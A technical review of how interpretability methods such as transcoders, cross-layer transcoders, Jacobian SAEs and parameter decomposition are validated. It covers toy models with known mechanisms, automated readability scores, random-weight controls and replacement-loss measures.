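Nobody understands the mechanism of a large language model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it is correct. Researchers can, however, build or train a small system whose mechanism they know, apply an interpretability method to it, and compare the resulting explanation with the known mechanism. If the explanation is wrong because the method's training objective favors a wrong explanation, the same problem may arise in large models, where the objective is the same. A correct explanation is weaker evidence about large models, because the small system may happen to suit the method. Neither result shows how often the method fails on large models.

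### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah used a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer easily learns the two-neuron solution.

Olah then made one input recur. In a fixed fraction of cases, the point $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots]$ took the place of the random input. The layer handles $p$ like any other input, with one neuron on for each of the three nonzero entries. But the transcoder learned an extra latent that handles all three entries at once, adding

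$$p\;\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this latent has the value 1 at $p$, where it writes exactly the right output, and it stays off whenever the first three entries add up to 2 or less. The latents that should have handled these entries had rotated so that they did not fire on $p$.

This description is false, since nothing in the layer responds specially to $p$. It can also give wrong outputs on nearby inputs. At $[1, 1, 0.8, 0, \dots]$, the latent writes 0.8 to all three outputs, while the layer's true outputs are 1, 1 and 0.8.

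The false latent needs both repetition and sparsity pressure. At $p$, the true solution has three active latents, and the memorising solution replaces them with one. If $p$ makes up a fraction $f$ of the data and each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, memorising lowers the average loss by about $2\lambda f$, which is zero if either $f$ or $\lambda$ is zero. It doesn't raise the loss on other inputs as long as the dictionary has a spare latent. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both, that their product determined whether memorising latents formed. With 5% repetition, the effect was marginal.

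Web text contains many passages that recur word for word, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models probably meet the first condition. However, a language model may itself have memorised such a passage, and a latent for it would then accurately describe the model. The latent alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has memorised the passage.

### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms differ in how they respond to small changes. At $p$, raising $x_1$ slightly raises only $y_1$ in the original layer, but in the memorising transcoder it raises all three outputs. With $s = 1$, the Jacobians on the first three coordinates are

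$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs at $p$ are identical, but the cosine similarity between the Jacobians is only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the original layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, $\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$, to the transcoder's loss. Unlike the JSAE penalty, which makes a Jacobian sparse, this term makes the transcoder's Jacobian resemble the original layer's, whether or not the layer's is sparse.

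Computing both Jacobians in full would be very expensive. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, each has about 17 million entries per token. But one can estimate the difference from random vectors. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{layer}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2 = \|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Each product $Jv$ measures how the output changes when the input moves along $v$, and takes about as much computation as another pass or two through the layer. In the example, the two Jacobians differ by 1 in six places, so the right-hand side is 6. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, all three signs agree a quarter of the time. The left-hand side is 12 in that case and 4 otherwise, so its average is also 6.

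Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent in Olah's experiment, but the latents for the three entries of $p$ stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder could also produce the right slopes spuriously, through latents that do almost nothing else. Suppose a latent's value is $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ and its output weight is 0.01. At $x = 1$ it adds only 0.0001 to the output but 1 to the slope. An L1 penalty hardly discourages this, because the latent is barely active. Researchers who study adversarial attacks on neural networks call a similar trick gradient masking. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps considerably, since it comes closer to counting active latents. Another option is to penalise the size of each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its input and output weights. This product is 1 in the example, so the penalty on the latent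 would no longer be negligible.

Even a genuine perfect match to the layer's Jacobian may be undesirable if the layer is in superposition. Suppose a feature occupies ten neurons that also serve other features. When it is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. A good explanation should reproduce the large one and leave out the rest. This weakens the complaint that a transcoder's Jacobian has too low a rank, because some of the missing rank may be interference. But Olah offers no way to tell which small singular values are interference and which belong to the mechanism, so it is hard to say how close the match should be.

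### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A CLT can also get the number of steps wrong, because its latents can write to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons,

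$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$, so $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, which shows that the network works in two steps.

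Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. For comparison, they also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Both approaches reconstructed the network's activations perfectly. The second-layer transcoder read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the whole expression was true, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used eight first-layer latents and none in the second layer. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

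An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the inputs causing $i$ directly, without the intermediate values. But cutting the connection between the real network's two layers stops it from computing $i$.

A one-step substitute is possible because a single latent can detect a whole combination of inputs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. The loss favours such latents because using an extra CLT decoder to write to a second layer adds much less to the sparsity penalty than activating a second latent does. With TopK, the extra decoder doesn't count towards the sparsity limit.

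The one-step solution needs more latents, but as with the lookup table for addition, this is little disadvantage until the dictionary runs out of room. That would happen quickly in a larger version of the network, since ten XOR pairs instead of two would give 1,024 combinations to recognise. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts of this kind may be infeasible in realistic settings, which would force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps.

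Some readers of the study's first write-up questioned whether the skipped step matters. One cared about a false mechanism only if it leads to false predictions on new inputs, and wanted to see the CLT give wrong outputs on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers thought this test was interesting but argued that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

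The network supports this reply. The four latents $\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3)$, one for each choice of signs, sum to $i$ for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, even though the CLT's training data contained only the 16 corners. Outside that range, the sum can differ from the network's output. At $a = 1.5$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network gives 0.5 and the latents give 0. The CLT's own latents may not have this exact form. Still, a test on fractional inputs could miss the skipped step, while cutting the connection between the layers reveals it immediately.

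Another reader argued that a faithful one-layer CLT should exist, since a single MLP layer can perform this task. The authors replied that a one-layer CLT can reconstruct everything but can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

A language model has no known mechanism to compare with, so Lange and colleagues looked for side effects of skipping. They trained a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with 10,000 latents per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, the first layer had far more active latents than later layers, often over three times as many. The single-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, so the imbalance is not simply a property of GPT-2's activations.

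The shift of latents towards early layers is consistent with skipped steps, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that correctly merged repeated steps would also produce it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists through ten layers can look the same as a shortcut that skips nine of them.

The imbalance also appears in a larger model, but it is milder. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, the middle layers had the most active latents, and across layers 5 to 27 the number of active latents had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. But early layers had more active latents than their difficulty would suggest, with almost as many in layer 3 as at the peak. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this surplus to the same nearly free decoders. The tendency to favor early layers is therefore probably real, but the difficulty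 of the middle layers can outweigh it.

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs about nine times the penalty of writing to one. They had not tried it, but a reader who had done so while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents spread across layers. This single informal report is some evidence against the idea that a low penalty for writing to extra layers explains most of the imbalance. Another untested proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400.

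Lange and colleagues compared a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 2B with the public single-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope on several dozen prompts. They added up how much the latents of each layer contributed to the predicted token. In the single-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily with depth, while nearly all of the CLT's contributions came from the first two layers. Different teams trained the CLT and the single-layer transcoders, so differences in training may account for part of this.

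The two tools also gave different explanations of a memorised text. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the single-layer transcoders, one group of late latents promotes forms of "sell", another promotes present-tense verbs in lists, and together they produce the word. This suggests that the model applies general grammar with a small memorised correction. In the CLT, the latents that promote "sell" connect mainly to first- and second-layer latents that stand for particular tokens or are always on, which suggests pure memorisation.

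Lange and colleagues have some evidence that the grammar latents reflect something real in the model. The latents fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the model against their direction changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no counterpart to these latents. So Gemma seems to have a general representation of verb form that this CLT leaves out, although it is less certain that the model uses it when reciting the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the single-layer transcoders may have introduced structure that the model lacks, and that the CLT may be correct.

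A reader objected that this case shows only that one CLT missed one feature. The authors replied that they expect the loss to encourage CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, and that they were working on more cases. The Boolean network shows that the loss can reward skipping a step, but how often this happens in language models is still unknown.

### A language model with known neurons

The absolute-value layer and the Boolean network are far simpler than anything that processes language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose own neurons can serve as the known answer. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on any token:

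$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

Each neuron has a key, which is the row of $V_{\text{in}}$ that determines when it fires, and a value, which is the column of $V_{\text{out}}$ that it adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors.

The neurons are also fairly easy to describe. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 new examples. Its accuracy averaged 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than width. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific theme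 for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Within the range they tested, sparsity required relatively little extra width. A layer with eight active neurons had to be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same prediction loss.

A few neurons were often enough to reproduce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept about 95% of that probability when the researchers set all but 11 neurons to zero. When they set only those 11 to zero, about 20% remained. In 15 of 16 prompts, they reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. But a small set of neurons that reproduces a prediction may not contain the whole mechanism. For a prompt that ends with "looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", yet removing them left about 90% of the probability,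 so other neurons must also support that word.

Because the neurons are known, researchers can score SAEs and transcoders directly against them. At the middle layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the layer's output and a transcoder from its input to its output. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, the same numbers as the layer. For each neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the neuron's value, then averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, while random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 1% compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

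A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even a transcoder with the right form, width and sparsity had many latents that pointed well away from the true values. The match with the keys was worse, at 0.564. The transcoder's error was still only 1%, probably in part because the average cosine counts every neuron equally, while a rarely active neuron hardly affects the error. A low error therefore does not mean that a transcoder has found most of the layer's parts.

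The comparison with SAEs also favours the transcoder, because the layer has exactly a transcoder's form and a transcoder could reproduce it perfectly by copying its weights. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the layer suits an SAE too, since every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, which an SAE's decoder could hold. They also repeated the comparison with four and with 16 active latents, and with two other ways of choosing which latents are active, so that the transcoder no longer matched the layer exactly. The transcoder still scored higher each time. With four active latents, for instance, it scored 0.661 and the SAE 0.378.

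These replies reduce the worry but don't remove it. An SAE has to infer from the output alone which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors produced it, and its encoder may not be able to do this in one step. A transcoder reads the same input as the layer, so it can use the layer's own keys however many latents it keeps active. The result is good evidence that transcoders recover an already sparse computation better than SAEs do, but weak evidence of how well transcoders would describe the dense layers of ordinary models.

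The same study contains a layer that would make a harder test, a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons that the researchers trained to imitate the sparse layer. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse neuron, and each dense neuron responded to a mixture of about 150 sparse ones. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights (cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings). We would expect these results if the dense layer held the sparse neurons in superposition. Korznikov and colleagues did not report whether a transcoder trained on the dense layer would recover the original sparse neurons. Even that test would be imperfect, because the dense layer was trained only to match the sparse layer's outputs, which it does with an error of about 8%, and it may use a different mechanism.

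### Parameter decomposition on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on several toy networks, beginning with one that compresses five features into two dimensions and recovers them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ matters only when its feature is present, so a decomposition should find the individual columns. SPD used five of its 20 available subcomponents. These five matched the columns in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and in length to within 1%. The components from the older method, APD, were about 10% too short.

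The researchers then inserted between the two steps a 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. A transcoder with enough latents could split this linear map into ever narrower pieces. SPD used only two subcomponents, the fewest that can sum to the matrix, even though many more were available. This is direct evidence that SPD can avoid feature splitting, at least for a linear step.

The right answer was less certain for a third network, which computes 100 functions of the form $y = x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ with 50 neurons. SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, as the researchers expected, but they had been unsure how the output matrix should be split. APD had split it into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together, in effect a single part. The researchers concluded that SPD was right and that APD had been run with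 a poor setting for the number of active parts. However, SPD also split the output matrix into about one part per function when the penalty on importance was too strong. The researchers were therefore relying partly on SPD to determine the right answer.

Later work showed that they had also misunderstood part of what the network does. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the network's residual stream accidentally mixes its inputs, and this mixing lets the network outperform one that handles only 50 of the functions. Without the mixing, the advantage disappears. SPD may still have split the weights correctly, but the network is not the clean example of superposition it appeared to be.

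SPD also found the expected parts in versions of this network with two and three MLP layers, though the results depended on the random seed. The researchers grouped the subcomponents into larger mechanisms by hand, which they could do only because they knew the groups in advance.

The true mechanism is harder to establish in a transformer, even a tiny one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to a two-layer, attention-only model. In each sequence, a marker appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. To do this, the token after the first marker attends back to it, and then the final marker attends to that token and copies it. SPD recovered this circuit with one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, one in the first value matrix, and 11 in the second value matrix, which has to carry the identity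 of one token out of 128. The decomposed model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably. This may be harmless, since the answer depends on the first-layer attention of only one token. The paper concedes that the ground truth is difficult to establish even in this model, and that most of its evidence comes from ablations.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. When they chose three inputs of the 100-function network, they recovered exactly three parts of the input matrix. They also built a case in which the method fails by training a small transformer to copy a number while often switching off one of its two attention layers at random. The transformer therefore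 learned to copy the number with either layer alone, and the decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents.

This failure can occur even if the decomposition passes the test that every combination of removals must work. If the copying mechanism in one layer stays on, the output is the same whether the other layer's mechanism is on, off or partly on. The second mechanism therefore counts as unimportant, and the penalty on importance favors leaving it out. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of the same problem in how a small language model handles CSS, the code that styles web pages. If someone tried to erase an ability by removing only the parts that such a decomposition lists, the model could keep the ability.

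## Readability scores and controls with random weights

The mechanism inside a real language model is not known, so researchers can't check an explanation against it. Instead, they often test whether the explanation's units are readable, meaning that a short description of a unit predicts when it fires. There are too many units for people to check by hand, so language models write and test most of the descriptions.

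### How automated scoring works

A language model called the explainer reads passages in which a latent fires, with the active tokens highlighted, and describes what they have in common. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. In the original form of the test, called simulation, the judge estimates the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

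Detection and fuzzing take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. The neurons of the sparse TinyStories model scored 0.866 on a test of this kind. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the latent.

Intruder detection doesn't require a description of the unit. The judge sees several passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. This is easier when the activating passages share an obvious theme.

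A description can score well on detection even when it is too broad. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only when the word means a riverbank, and the explainer describes the latent as "the word 'bank'". If one passage in a thousand contains the word, 50 randomly chosen inactive passages will rarely include it, so the judge makes almost no mistakes.

The scores also depend only on when a latent fires, not on what it adds to the output. Olah's memorising latent would be easy to describe, so it would probably score very well even though it misrepresents the layer.

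### Transcoders, JSAEs and subcomponents

Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from 40 passages, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest. For fuzzing and detection, the same model then judged 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for SAEs and skip transcoders with 32 active latents:

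| Model | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE | Simulation: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-410m | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

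Ordinary transcoders did almost as well as skip transcoders on Pythia-160m, scoring 85.4% on fuzzing. As activations weakened, descriptions of transcoder latents also lost accuracy more slowly than descriptions of SAE latents.

The transcoders' advantage is consistent, but it may not come entirely from the method. The SAEs read the MLP layer's output while the transcoders read its input, and latents may be easier to describe at one place than at the other. The fuzzing gap also shrinks from 12 points in the smallest model to 4 in the largest, but the dictionaries differed in size, so model size may not be the cause.

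Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scored SAEs of three sizes on each of two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. These choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. Comparisons within a row of the table avoid this problem because both methods were scored the same way.

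Farnik and colleagues used fuzzing to compare JSAEs with ordinary SAEs on every second layer of Pythia-410m and every layer of Pythia-70m, and found about equal scores. In the post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik adds that JSAEs may do slightly better, though the difference may not be statistically significant. The Jacobian penalty therefore does little or no harm to readability. Fuzzing can't show whether the penalty helps people understand the layer, because it scores each latent separately and doesn't test the links between them.

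*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used intruder detection to compare VPD subcomponents with transcoder latents. A subcomponent counted as active on a token if it had causal importance there. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 greatly improved the subcomponents' scores. With this threshold, they were competitive with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, and more coherent than transcoders trained end to end, that is, to preserve the model's final output. VPD also trains on the final output, so its training objective is closer to that of the end-to-end transcoders.

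The team justifies the cut by showing that small importances hardly affect the model's predictions. Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above zero gave a prediction loss of 2.94, and keeping only those above 0.1 gave 2.95. This is a reasonable defence, though dropping the weakest activations of transcoder latents might also raise the latents' scores.

A more serious problem is that the two scores measure different things. A transcoder latent's own encoder determines when it fires, but a separate importance network determines when a subcomponent is important. A subcomponent's high score may therefore partly reflect what that network has learned about the text.

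### Readable latents in random models

Readable latents might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained vectors that convert tokens to activations and back. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

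Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, sampled 100 latents from each and scored them by fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge rates a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9b, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The scores also did not separate trained from random models in Pythia-410m.

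The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that readability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found that latents from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could get high detection scores, although they did not recur when the SAE started from a different random seed.

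Random models can produce readable latents because they still treat the same token in a consistent way. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find them. The nonlinear steps complicate this argument, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes increase it. One latent from the untrained Pythia-6.9b fires on the word "papers", a pattern that is easy to describe and predict. The control with fresh noise removes the consistency between occurrences of a word, and the scores fall to chance.

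A "papers" latent in a model with random weights accurately reflects information in the activations, but its high score is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the average scores had hidden. For each latent, they calculated what share $p_t$ of its activation fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

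A latent's entropy is zero if it fires on only one token and 2 bits if it fires equally on four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random models. Some latents in the trained models had both high entropy and high readability scores, meaning they fired on many tokens for a reason the explainer could describe. In the random models, latents that fired on many tokens generally scored worse. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, because a latent for "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" also fires on several tokens.

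Other methods of looking for readable units do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw dimensions of three models, without an SAE. Average detection scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in versions with random weights. In two of the random models, none of 175 candidate features reached 0.75, and in the third, 11 did. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between token vectors that survive random projection, much as Heap and colleagues suggest.

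### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder trained normally. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. In a third version, the encoder directions stayed random, and only the decoder and the firing thresholds trained.

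In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents, the soft-frozen SAE had an average readability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because readability depends on when a latent fires, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. The SAE with a random encoder is the better baseline, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. So readability scores do seem to distinguish a trained encoder from a random one.

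The limit on the decoder is also loose enough that a soft-frozen latent can turn a long way towards a feature. If $r$ is the latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the limit allows the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

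Korznikov and colleagues also used two tests that don't rely on descriptions. In sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept from other text and measured how well it classified new examples. In causal editing, they transferred latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model's output then placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 on both. The SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.73 on editing.

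No single random version matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder scored about 0.55 on editing. Across two models and three training seeds, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the gaps are small given how severely the random versions were restricted. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the soft-frozen limit to 0.95, a decoder vector could reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, yet the editing score was still 0.68.

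Their experiment on artificial data is better evidence that SAEs can miss real features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered only three features. Unlike the features of a real model, the artificial ones were independent of each other, so these percentages may not apply to real models.

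Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs, and they did not test transcoders. Others have since applied the check to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect traces of fine-tuning in a model's activations, then repeated the analysis with random encoder directions. The random directions also detected the traces, so the paper concludes that the finding is not evidence about the SAE's features.

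### Jacobian sparsity in trained and random models

Jacobian sparsity distinguishes trained models from randomised ones better than readability scores do. Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs and ordinary SAEs on trained and randomised versions of Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, using one MLP layer from each. They measured the proportion of Jacobian entries for active latents that exceeded various small thresholds, averaged over 10 million tokens.

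The Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained models than in the random ones, with both kinds of SAE. The Jacobian penalty also made a much larger relative difference in the trained models. So the penalty cannot produce this much sparsity in every MLP layer, and the trained layers probably have some structure that makes it possible. Ordinary SAEs captured only a little of this structure, since the difference between trained and random models was fairly small without the penalty.

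The count would also fall if training shrank the layer's output without removing any links. Farnik and colleagues addressed this problem when comparing JSAEs with ordinary SAEs, but not when comparing trained models with random ones.

A ratio of norms would be a better measure here, such as the sum of the absolute entries divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the mixing layer, this ratio is $4/2 = 2$ with the original four links and $2\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 1.41$ with the two links that JSAE training would favor. Halving every entry doesn't change either value. The ratio would still change if some output directions were stretched more than others.

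If the difference remains after such checks, it is good evidence that Jacobian sparsity reflects something models learn. The links may still not be the model's true mechanism. They connect latents that result from the training objective, and the rest of the model may not use those latents as separate units. The model may also depend on parts of the layer's output that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

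## Tests that put the approximation in place of the layer

Researchers can test whether an approximation leaves out anything the model depends on by running the model on ordinary text and replacing the layer's output with the approximation's. The later layers then continue from the replaced output. If the predictions get much worse, the approximation has left out something that matters.

### Three measures of a replacement

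Call the original layer $f$ and its replacement $\hat f$. (For an SAE on the layer's output, $\hat f(x)$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $f(x)$.) The three main measures are

$$\text{reconstruction error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\hat f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\bar f\|^2}, \qquad \text{replacement loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\hat f} - \mathcal{L}_{f},$$

$$\text{Jacobian alignment} = \mathbb{E}\,\cos\!\big(J_f(x),\, J_{\hat f}(x)\big).$$

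Here $\bar f$ is the layer's average output, so an error of 1 means the approximation does no better than always outputting that average. $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true next token.

An exact copy of the layer would get a perfect score on all three, so a poor score is always a reason for doubt. But only a low replacement loss is close to a requirement. A layer in superposition adds to its output some noise that the rest of the model ignores, and a good explanation could leave that noise out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives this as a reason for not training VPD to match the model's hidden activations. VPD still matches them fairly well, with an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when the team added a loss for it. Olah has doubts about a perfect Jacobian match for the same reason.

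An approximation can have a low reconstruction error and still be unfaithful, because the error weights each direction by its variance. Suppose a layer writes to one direction with variance 100 that no later layer reads, and to another with variance 1 that determines the answer. An approximation that drops the second direction has an error of about 1%. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. An SAE trained partly to preserve the output used two latents there.

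Replacement loss reflects which parts of the activations the model uses, but only through their effect on its final predictions. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs solely to preserve those predictions. The resulting latents differed between random seeds, and the later layers processed the reconstructed activations differently from the originals. Dictionaries that preserve predictions equally well can also differ in what they have found. In models that play board games, where researchers know which board properties to look for, dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered these properties better than dictionaries with 4,096, although the usual scores for reconstruction and preserved behaviour did not distinguish them.

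When replacement loss is averaged over tokens, improvements on some can cancel damage on others. Many researchers therefore use the KL divergence, which compares the full sets of probabilities before and after the replacement and is zero only when they are identical. Others report the share of loss "recovered" relative to a model without the layer's output, which depends on how the output is removed. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.1 with the approximation, 5.0 with the output set to zero, and 3.5 with the output set to its average, the approximation recovers 95% of the loss relative to the zero baseline and 80% relative to the average baseline. Shi and colleagues found both baselines in the literature.

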